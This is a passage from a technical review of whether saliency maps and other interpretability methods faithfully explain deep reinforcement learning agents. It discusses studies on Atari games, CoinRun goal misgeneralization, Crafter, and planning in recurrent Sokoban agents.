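Seven more students chose the control agent after seeing the maps, and 21 of the 31 named the hint pixels as the hint-trained agent's main source of information. Everyone saw the maps second, so the second viewing itself may have helped. But the students generally said they switched because the hint-trained agent attended to "the green dots."

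This is good evidence that the maps can reveal a cue that determines an agent's actions. But the case was easy, because the hints were in a fixed place, away from the game objects, and gave the answer on their own.

The test does not validate the critic's maps, because the agents learned to copy an expert's choices, not to predict reward. The hints would be of little use even to a well-trained critic, since knowing that the expert is about to move left barely helps to predict how many points are still to come. A faithful map of the value prediction might therefore not highlight the hint pixels.

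### Forty-six claims

Outside such planted cases, researchers rarely checked their interpretations. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents, with 46 claims in total. In all 46, researchers took bright areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained what the agent had learned. Only three of the claims came with further evidence.

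One of the three concerned a Seaquest agent that seemed not to have learned to surface for oxygen. The researchers ran more episodes and found that it mostly died of suffocation. The other two came from a 2019 paper by Annasamy and Sycara, who suspected that their agents had memorized the games. They added a pellet beside a familiar route in Ms. Pac-Man, and the agent did not collect it. They inverted a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them.

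Researchers tested only 7 percent of the claims. All three checks supported the original claims, so the 7 percent figure does not measure how often the explanations were wrong.

At least one untested claim was about value. In 2016, Zahavy and colleagues used gradient maps to argue that a DQN based its value estimates on the displayed score. They suggested training an agent without the score pixels but did not run this experiment.

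Some claims were too vague to test. One said that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show this to be false. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating claims in a fixed form:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behavior B}

For the Breakout tunnel, X is the bricks, R is identifying a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to hit the ball toward it. Each part can fail separately. The saliency map can highlight the bricks even if the network cannot identify tunnels in general, and the network can identify tunnels without aiming at them. For a claim about a critic, B would have to be a change in the value prediction, such as a rise whenever a tunnel opens.

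### Changing pixels and changing the game's state

Every perturbation map already involves an experiment, but only on the picture. If a researcher blurs the ball, the game still has a ball in the same place, and the blurred frame is one that the game would never draw. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change by what they alter:

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
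|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changes | Same | Same | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Changes | Same | Mirroring the wall, so the tunnel is on the other side |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Changes | Moving the agent to a new position |

In causal modeling, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that alters more than the researcher intended. Most saliency methods distort the image, but claims about tunnels or enemies are about the game's state. Changing that state while preserving the game's semantics is therefore a better test of such claims.

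Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object and then draws the frame. The resulting frames have no black rectangles or blurred patches, but they can still be unfamiliar to the agent. For example, an agent that always digs its tunnel on the left may never have encountered one on the right.

They trained A2C agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. For each altered state, they made gradient, blur and object saliency maps. Their Breakout illustration shows separate maps for the actor and the critic. Elsewhere they describe saliency as a change in the logits, so the Amidar measurements appear to concern the choice of action. They do not report Amidar results for the critic separately.

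### The moved tunnel

Atrey and colleagues reasoned that if the agent had learned to recognize tunnels, the tunnel should stay about equally bright in the saliency map wherever it is. They shifted the bricks sideways and measured the saliency around the tunnel. The saliency weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. Mirroring the wall, with or without the ball and paddle, did not preserve the pattern either.

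They concluded that the brightness depended heavily on location, and that a tunnel and a bright patch appearing together does not show that one causes the other. This finding undermines the claim that the agent had learned a general concept of a tunnel. It is weaker evidence about the agent's behavior, because they compared saliency maps with each other and did not report whether the agent aimed at the moved tunnel.

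This experiment also did not include the agent that inspired the best-known version of the claim. Greydanus and colleagues based their "tunneling mode" on the critic's saliency map for an agent with an LSTM, but the agents in this experiment had no memory.

### The score in Amidar

In saliency maps for Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the agent's own character. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score to guide its route. The game is deterministic, so the score could indicate how far along a familiar path the agent was.

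Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 steps of 50 episodes for each. All four changes altered the total reward, typically because the agent died early. Yet the saliency of the score followed much the same course over time as in the unaltered game. They then calculated how closely the change in reward tracked the change in saliency:

| Displayed score | Object maps | Gradient maps | Blur maps |
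|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | – | −0.10 |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | 0.281 | −0.02 |
| Fixed | 0.041 | 0.286 | −0.02 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | 0.261 | −0.09 |

The main text reports that the object-map correlations are insignificant for all but one of the changes, but in the paper's appendix, three of the four have very small p-values and only the fixed score is insignificant (p = 0.20). The correlations are still weak, and neither version of the significance test is very reliable, because neighboring time steps are not independent. Atrey and colleagues also set saliency to zero after an agent died and carried its last reward forward, which could create a correlation by itself.

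They concluded that saliency does not determine behavior, since similar maps accompanied quite different results. That is correct, but it does not make the maps unfaithful. The maps highlighted the score, and changing the score affected how well the agent played, so the agent depended on it. A network that uses the score should also remain sensitive to that part of the screen when the score shown is wrong. The maps did not show how the agent used the score, and nothing about how saliency methods work suggests that they would.

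The result is also specific to this game and these agents. In Breakout, recoloring the score display had no measurable effect on reward, as the previous section described.

### Enemies near the player

Enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues measured the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved enemies closer to or farther from the player and measured saliency again. A negative correlation in the table means that nearer enemies were more salient.

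| Enemy | Object maps, ordinary play | Object maps, enemy moved | Blur maps, ordinary play | Blur maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The correlation of −0.298 is probably a misprint for −0.030, because its reported p-value is 0.35, and a correlation that strong over 1,000 frames would have a far smaller p-value.

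Atrey and colleagues report no correlation with any of the three methods. This is roughly right for the object maps, except for enemy 4. In the blur maps, however, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were near during ordinary play, so the visual impression had some basis. When the researchers moved the enemies, the relation mostly disappeared, and only a weak one remained for enemy 1.

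One would expect this if something else in the game made enemies both near and bright, such as the part of the board where they tended to meet the player. Watching more episodes is therefore not enough to test an explanation, because here they would have repeated the misleading correlation.

### Misreported or over-read

In all three cases, a person's explanation failed, which could be because the map misdescribed the network or because the person read too much into a correct map. The experiments mostly do not separate these possibilities, because they measured how saliency responded to a change in the game but did not compare that with how the network responded.

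If a saliency map is bright over a tunnel on the left but dim once the tunnel is moved to the right, two more runs of the network can show whether the map is wrong. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the critic predicts 40 with the tunnel on the left and 30 when it is filled in. The researcher then runs the critic with the tunnel on the right, and again with that tunnel filled in. If the predictions are 31 and 30, the dim patch is correct, and the mistake was to assume that the network recognized tunnels everywhere. If they are 40 and 30, the map has missed a large effect.

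Atrey and colleagues expected similar maps because they assumed that a learned policy should respond in the same way to states with the same meaning. That assumption is a hypothesis about the agent and may be false. There is even less reason to expect a value prediction to stay the same. If the agent cannot aim at a tunnel on the right, it will collect fewer points from there. A critic that predicts a lower value for the moved tunnel may therefore be accurate, and a map that changes with the prediction may be faithful.

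The Amidar score is clearer evidence of over-reading, because the maps marked something that did affect play. The question remains open for the tunnel and the enemies. The paper concludes that saliency maps cannot be trusted to show causal relationships between concepts and behavior. Its evidence supports this but does not show that the maps misrepresent the effects of pixels.

Some separate evidence suggests that people learn little about an agent's strategy from saliency maps. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports that participants in an earlier study did no better with saliency maps than with a selection of important moments from the game, and reached 37 percent of the maximum score for understanding the agent. Participants in the newer study reached 50 percent with counterfactual images, which show how a frame would have to differ for the agent to act differently. This comparison is rough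 because the two groups took part in separate studies. The counterfactual images did not help people choose the right agent for a task.

### Agents with memory

Atrey and colleagues expect parts of their approach to work on recurrent agents, but they do not expect repeated interventions to work, because these agents can memorize what they have seen. If a researcher resets the score every few steps, the agent's hidden state accumulates a history that no real game could produce. The agent's response at step 100 then reflects every earlier reset as well as the current one.

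The response to even a single change can be ambiguous. If the tunnel moves from left to right between two frames, the agent's memory may still contain the old wall. A weak response could mean that the agent does not recognize the new tunnel or that its memory affects the response more than the current frame does. Changing the game before the episode begins avoids this conflict because the agent builds its memory from a consistent history. But it also gives the agent time to act differently, so the researcher can no longer compare two otherwise identical moments.

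### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The clearest later example is Pong, where the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. An agent can therefore locate the ball by looking at the opponent's paddle. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports a 99.6 percent correlation between the heights of the ball and that paddle.

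The researchers came across the problem while building agents that choose actions with a readable decision tree. The tree's inputs are objects and the relations between them, such as vertical distance. In Pong, the tree based a decision on the distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. To find out whether ordinary agents did something similar, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The performance of PPO agents that had learned from pixels fell to the level of random play, and DQN agents showed similar drops.

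Saliency maps had not exposed this dependence. The maps of the PPO and DQN agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which is also what one would expect from an agent that tracks the ball and aims past its opponent. Delfosse and colleagues argue that the result casts doubt on the faithfulness and granularity of such maps. The objection to granularity is convincing, since the maps could not show what the agent used the opponent's paddle for. The objection to faithfulness is less convincing, because hiding the opponent ruined the agent's play, so the maps correctly highlighted it. Highlighting the ball would be wrong only if the ball made no difference to the agent's output, and the agent's failure without the opponent does not show that.

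An invisible opponent also makes the screen look unfamiliar. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Pong in which every object looks normal. The source code of the Atari games is not public, so they changed the game by overwriting cells in the console's memory. Pong stores the opponent's position in two cells, but immediately overwrites any change to one of them, so they controlled the other. They made the opponent stand still after returning the ball and move again once the agent had hit it back. The first player to reach 21 points wins, and the table gives the average margin.

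| Player | Normal opponent | Opponent that stands still |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on the normal game | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| PPO, trained on the altered game | – | 18.1 |
| People | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random actions | – | −20.1 |

The altered game was not too hard, since agents trained on it won easily and people did about as well as before. The original agents' drop of almost 29 points therefore supports the view that they relied on the opponent's movement. They still did better than random play, perhaps because they also used the ball, or because staying level with the motionless paddle let them catch flat shots.

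Others had suspected the problem before Delfosse and colleagues, who describe it as previously unknown. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) compared Pong agents trained against two kinds of opponent. Its results suggested that when the opponent always follows the ball, agents use the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position. Earlier still, Greydanus and colleagues had concluded that their Pong agent was exploiting its opponent, but their maps did not point to the opponent's paddle.

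A readable copy of an agent can't settle the question either. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) fitted small decision trees to the actions of trained networks and converted the trees into programs that people can read and edit. They note that saliency maps reveal which inputs affect an agent's decisions but not how the agent uses them. A tree shows how inputs are used only in the tree itself, not in the network it imitates. When the positions of the ball and the opponent are 99.6 percent correlated, a tree that follows either one can imitate the same network almost equally well, so only a game that separates the two positions can show which one the network uses.

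All these results concern how the agent plays, because the researchers recorded scores and not value predictions. The critic's prediction can reasonably depend on the opponent's paddle. If the ball is flying toward the top corner and the opponent is at the bottom, the agent is about to win a point. We would therefore expect a value map to highlight the opponent even if the agent's actor tracked the ball perfectly, so such a map could not reveal the shortcut.

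### Making games easier

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to more than 200 variations of 33 Atari games. Most make the game easier, for example by stopping the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road. More than 120 people practiced one game each and then played both the original and a variation. Their scores clearly improved on 13 of the 15 games in the comparison. The agents mostly got worse. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based algorithms, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

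Blüml and colleagues argue that saliency maps help locate the decisive areas of the screen but do not explain the reasoning behind an action, and that only altering the game can expose shortcuts. They take the drops in score on altered games as proof that the agents rely on shortcuts. Human success on these games rules out greater difficulty as the explanation, but the agents may have failed simply because the situation was new to them. In Pong, the researchers changed the game to test a specific hypothesis about the opponent's paddle. In Freeway, however, a lower score with stopped cars does not identify which cue the agent had been using.

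### Two balls and moving buttons

Saliency can also lead to correct predictions. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a custom version of Pong with two balls. For some A2C agents, only the white ball affected the reward, and the yellow one was a distraction. Others also earned a reward each time they hit the yellow ball with the paddle. In the measurements, the first group put more relevance on the white ball and the second put more on the yellow one.

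Each of the 20 agents per version then played 100 trials in which it could reach only one of the two balls. The agents most often went for the ball with more relevance, and swapping the colors did not change their preference. Agents whose yellow ball was useless still gave it some relevance and sometimes played it. Gradients, SmoothGrad and a blur method gave the same pattern of relevance.

This test succeeded partly because it only compared the total relevance of two objects to predict which one the agent would choose, and assumed nothing about what the network had learned. As in the study's Breakout experiment, the result supports a link between relevance and action but does not show that the maps describe the value prediction.

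Another experiment in the same study is less conclusive. Simulated arms had to press one of four colored buttons, and the agents relied more on the sense of their own joints than on vision. The researchers suspected that the agents had memorized where the buttons were. New agents trained with buttons that moved by up to 10 centimeters gave the buttons significantly more relevance. But the new agents also scored far worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the original agents, so the two groups differed in skill as well as in what they had to look at. Moving the buttons for the original agents would have tested the suspicion directly.

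## Edits inside the agent and the CoinRun case

Changing a game shows what an agent responds to, but not which part of the network produces the response. Researchers look for that part by editing the network and checking whether the agent acts differently. They can change its weights so that a feature has no effect, or write new values into its hidden state. One such experiment, on the video game CoinRun, began with saliency maps of a value prediction.

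### What the value maps showed in CoinRun

In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps from left to right past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin. The game generates a new level for every episode, but the coin is always at the far end. Collecting the coin gives the only reward, so the value prediction estimates the probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for the time it takes.

In 2020, Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata and colleagues trained a PPO agent on this game for about 2 billion steps. They chose a network without memory to avoid having to show several frames at once. Each input was a single 64 × 64 image, with two small squares in the top left corner whose shades gave the agent's speed. A map of one frame therefore covered everything the prediction depended on.

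They applied integrated gradients to the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels, using the hidden-layer method described earlier. To find the few channels that mattered most, they collected value attributions from several thousand frames and ran non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few patterns. Each pattern consisted almost entirely of one channel. They labeled the patterns by looking at the image patches that produced the strongest responses, and found patterns for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

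The maps usually had the expected signs. Coins raised the predicted value, which Hilton and colleagues called "good news," and enemies lowered it. The labels were only approximate, since the coin pattern also responded to one of the speed squares when the agent was running right at full speed.

They then looked for moments when the prediction was badly off. In one episode it jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single frame. The map attributed the jump to the coin pattern, which had responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall. In another frame the prediction fell from 94 to 85 percent because the buzzsaw pattern had responded to the agent itself as it crouched. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's actions.

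These explanations are plausible, but they were drawn from the saliency maps, so they can't also serve as evidence that the maps are faithful. Painting over the yellow-brown shape and running the network again would have tested the first explanation. The map of the false buzzsaw was also flawed because most of its features had large positive and negative scores at once. Hilton and colleagues had no good explanation for this.

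### Removing a feature from the weights

To test the labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network so that later layers no longer received a chosen pattern. If v is the pattern's direction among the 32 channels, the edit multiplies the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

This removes the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, with two channels and v = (1, 0), activations of (3, 2) become (0, 2). Because each pattern was almost a single channel, the edit was close to switching that channel off.

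They ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it had collided with when it failed:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

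Removing the buzzsaw pattern made failures at buzzsaws about 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on other failures, so the attribution had identified something the agent used to avoid buzzsaws. The edit raised the failure rate by 12.4 percentage points, 39 percent of the 31.8-point increase from making the buzzsaws invisible. Repeating the edit could not raise this share beyond about 50 percent without damaging the agent's other abilities. The network evidently had other ways to detect buzzsaws that the maps had not revealed.

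In addition, the maps explained the critic's value estimate, V, but the test measured collisions, which result from the agent's actions. The edited layer feeds both the actor and the critic, so the experiment shows that the pattern matters to the actor, but not that its value attribution was the right size. A researcher could check the size by recording V on frames with a buzzsaw before and after the edit and comparing the change with the pattern's score. Some mismatch would be normal even if the attribution were calculated correctly, because integrated gradients divide joint effects among the patterns involved, while removing one pattern removes its joint effects entirely.

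Hilton and colleagues suspected they could find such clear patterns only because CoinRun's levels vary so much. Their diversity hypothesis is that interpretable features tend to form if and only if training is varied enough. Two researchers rated the features of agents trained on different numbers of levels. On average, they judged 20 percent of the features interpretable after training on 100 levels and 84 percent after training on 100,000.

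The ratings were subjective, and the researchers could partly guess which agent they were looking at. They also rated features lower if the value attribution fell on background objects, which a faithful map should highlight if the agent has memorized its 100 levels. The hypothesis is therefore more about how easy maps are to understand than how faithful they are.

### Moving the coin

CoinRun varies the layout of its levels but always puts the coin at the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on a version with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

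The researchers also tested the agent that Hilton and colleagues had published, with the same result. Its value maps had shown the coin raising the agent's value prediction, yet when the coin was moved, the agent collected it only if it happened to run into it. Anyone who had concluded from the maps that the agent was heading for the coin would have been wrong.

They next used Hilton's tools to make value maps for the levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. The patterns were also harder to label because several mixed coins with buzzsaws or colored ground. The value estimate over one whole episode gave a clearer result. It may have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall.

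Langosco and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The average prediction was much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In gradient maps of the value output, the end wall was at least as bright as the coin. The researchers warned that the coin might still matter somewhat, and that the signs in these maps were often hard to understand.

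Hilton agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but saw several problems with the new value maps. The published agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels came from a later version without the speed squares, so the frames were unfamiliar for reasons other than the coin's position. The researchers had also used the altered levels both to choose the patterns and to calculate their scores. The original coin pattern might still have had some effect on the value, but too little for the factorization to select it. Hilton suggested choosing the patterns on ordinary levels and then measuring them on the altered ones.

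Even a real drop in the coin's attribution could occur because the coin pattern responds less to a moved coin or because the later layers give that response less weight. Hilton thought both were probably happening.

### Why a map might mark a coin that the agent ignores

The map may have been faithful, but to a feature that works only in context. In training, every coin was at the end of a level, so the network never had to distinguish a coin from a coin near a wall. The sizes of the network's filters imply that each position in the third convolutional layer depends on a patch of 24 × 24 pixels, more than a third of the screen's width, so a pattern labeled "coin" can easily depend on the wall beside the coin as well. The background shape that raised the prediction from 95 to 98 percent was also next to a wall.

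Here is an example with made-up numbers. Let c be 1 if a coin is visible and w be 1 if the end wall is visible, and suppose that

V = 0.90 + 0.05w + 0.03cw

At the end of an ordinary level, V is 0.98, and deleting the coin lowers it to 0.95. In the middle of a level, where w = 0, adding a coin leaves V at 0.90. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the coin a score of 0.015 at the end of the level and 0 in the middle. Both saliency maps are therefore correct in showing the coin as bright at the end and dark in the middle.

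Alternatively, the critic may have learned to value coins anywhere while the actor learned only to run right. The actor does not use the critic's output to choose actions, so the two can disagree. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin and McInroe, 2025) found that the actor and critic specialize when they do not share layers. The actor's layers tend to represent information relevant to actions, and the critic's represent information about value and the game's dynamics. But if the CoinRun critic valued coins anywhere, its prediction should have risen clearly at a moved coin and the map should have stayed bright.

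The map could also have been misleading from the start, because its scores depend on the all-zero baseline. A coin could get a positive score even if deleting it from a real frame did not change the predicted value.

These explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Delete the coin at the end of an ordinary level | Add a coin in mid-level | Map of a moved coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature depends on context | V falls | V stays the same | Dark |
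| The critic values coins anywhere | V falls | V rises | Bright |
| The map is misleading | V stays the same | V stays the same | Dark or bright |

The results with moved coins count against the explanation that the critic values coins anywhere. Deleting the coin from an ordinary final frame would distinguish between the other two explanations. The 950 images suggest that V would stay the same, but Langosco and colleagues trained their agents separately, with a different network and about a tenth as many steps. An average could also hide a small effect, and the prediction has little room to rise near the end of a level. For the published agent, a feature that depends on context seems more likely because the one false coin did raise V, though this is weak evidence. Running the network four times per level would settle the question.

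The actor and critic did differ, but in how they treated the end wall rather than the coin. Langosco and colleagues changed the wall so that the agent could walk through it. The agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. In the typical episode they show, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall and then fell. They concluded that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall.

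But the critic may not have learned a different goal. In training, a position just before the end wall was always close to the coin, so a high prediction there was correct. The agent had never seen the area beyond the wall, so its predictions there may be lower only because the images were unfamiliar.

Varying the coin's position during training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents ignored the coin much less often if just 2 percent of their training levels had randomly placed coins. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the original experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and got the same failure. When they spread the training coins over the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. For such an agent, faithful value maps should mark the coin wherever it appears.

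### A diamond and a pickaxe

A newer experiment shows that a critic can assign value to an object in one context and not in another. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied a PPO agent without memory in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent receives a list of symbols instead of pixels, so the researchers could add or remove an object without leaving a black patch or a blur.

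A player can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. The researchers made four versions of each state, with only a diamond, only the pickaxe, both, or neither. They left out states in which the agent had the materials to make the pickaxe, since a diamond could be valuable there even without the pickaxe. In 95.61 percent of cases, the critic's prediction was highest when both objects were present. For iron and a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.67 percent.

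A faithful value map should therefore often highlight a diamond when the agent has the pickaxe and give it much less weight otherwise. The test requires only that the combination rank first, so it does not show that a diamond has no effect without the pickaxe. The success rates also do not show how much the prediction changed.

The pickaxe itself can lower the prediction. Crafter rewards each achievement only once per episode, so a full inventory means most of the rewards have already been collected. When Naderi and colleagues swapped inventories between early and late states, the late inventory lowered the prediction in both states for 89.1 percent of episode pairs. An unsigned saliency map could not show whether the pickaxe raised or lowered the prediction.

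They also linked the critic's output to behavior. The agent ended 69 percent of its episodes by entering lava, and the predicted value was negative in 71.84 percent of the states just before it did so. They interpreted this as the agent avoiding further losses of health, each of which reduces its reward. However, predictions are close to zero for most of the later game. The 71.84 percent figure would be more informative if compared with the share of negative predictions in similar states where the agent stayed out of the lava.

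### Plans in the hidden state

The CoinRun and Crafter agents had no memory. The most detailed experiments on recurrent agents use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. Several teams have studied the deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), an actor-critic network whose memory stores a set of numbers for each square of the board. The version they studied has three LSTM layers, each of which runs three times per move.

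Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in this memory. They used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations, rather than saliency maps, whose results can depend on subjective interpretation. For each square, one probe received the 32 numbers stored there and predicted whether a box would later leave the square and in which direction. Another predicted how the agent would next enter the square. Probes given the raw board did far worse, so the memory contained information about future moves that was not easy to read from the board.

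A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the agent's memory. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the direction that the probe associated with "never" to the activations at every square on the short route, and the direction for the desired move at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

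| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits did much better than the control in every layer, which is strong evidence that the agent acts on these plans. Some random edits also worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between random directions. An arbitrary disturbance on the short route may sometimes be enough to send the agent the other way.

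There were 200 handmade levels of each type. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. Their box probe predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing the memory according to this probe changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3 percent of cases. The figure was 82.5 percent when they counted an edit as successful if it worked for any alternative direction that did not immediately ruin the level.

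The probe for the agent's own moves was also fairly accurate, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 72.3 percent. But edits based on it worked in only 7.1 percent of cases, or 20.7 percent by the looser count. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much the network uses the information the probe detects.

In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state and found 59 that store parts of the planned route. The probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, which may explain why edits based on them often failed. Editing the agent-movement channels directly succeeded in 53.2 percent of cases by the generous count, compared with 20.7 percent for the probe.

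They also erased what selected channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 route channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 percent. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen route channels, which lowered it by 41.3 percent. The agent thus relied on a stored plan even though it could see the whole board at every step.

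In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) applied the probes of Bush and colleagues to new recurrent Sokoban agents. A four-layer agent had a more complete plan at first, but a two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves and played almost as well. This fits the idea that the smaller network keeps working on its plan from one move to the next, though the researchers did not test this here by editing the plan.

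Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it plans, without showing them the findings published by Bush and colleagues. The team recovered an average of 75.8 percent of the main findings. It did better at reading future moves from the network than at showing how plans form or using edits to change them. The language models may have been trained on the published paper, but other systems built on similar models recovered less than 20 percent, so recall alone probably does not explain the result.

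### What an input map would miss in Sokoban

A saliency map of the input can highlight the boxes, walls and targets, but the agent's plan is a route across empty floor. Blurring a uniform area has no effect, so the map would not highlight the route even if the agent was about to follow it. Maps of earlier frames would not show the route either, because it exists only in the agent's hidden state.

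The plan can also change while the board stays the same. When Taufeeque and colleagues showed the network the opening position several times before letting it move, its plan became longer and more accurate. Six extra repetitions raised the success rate by 4.7 percent. The screen had not changed, so a difference in pixels could not explain the agent's better move.

All these edits tested actions, and much less is known about the critic. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan but did not find one. In their 2025 follow-up, they suggested that the value output probably counts the active squares in the route channels, but they did not test this.

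The scoring rules can be used to test whether the critic uses the plan. Each move subtracts 0.1 points, placing a box on a target earns 1, and finishing the level earns 10. With two boxes left and 20 moves to go, the remaining undiscounted reward is 2 + 10 − 2 = 10. A route that takes 30 moves leaves 9. If the critic uses the stored plan, writing the longer route into the hidden state should lower V by roughly 1 before the agent moves or the board changes. Recording V during the edits that Bush and colleagues made would test this prediction.
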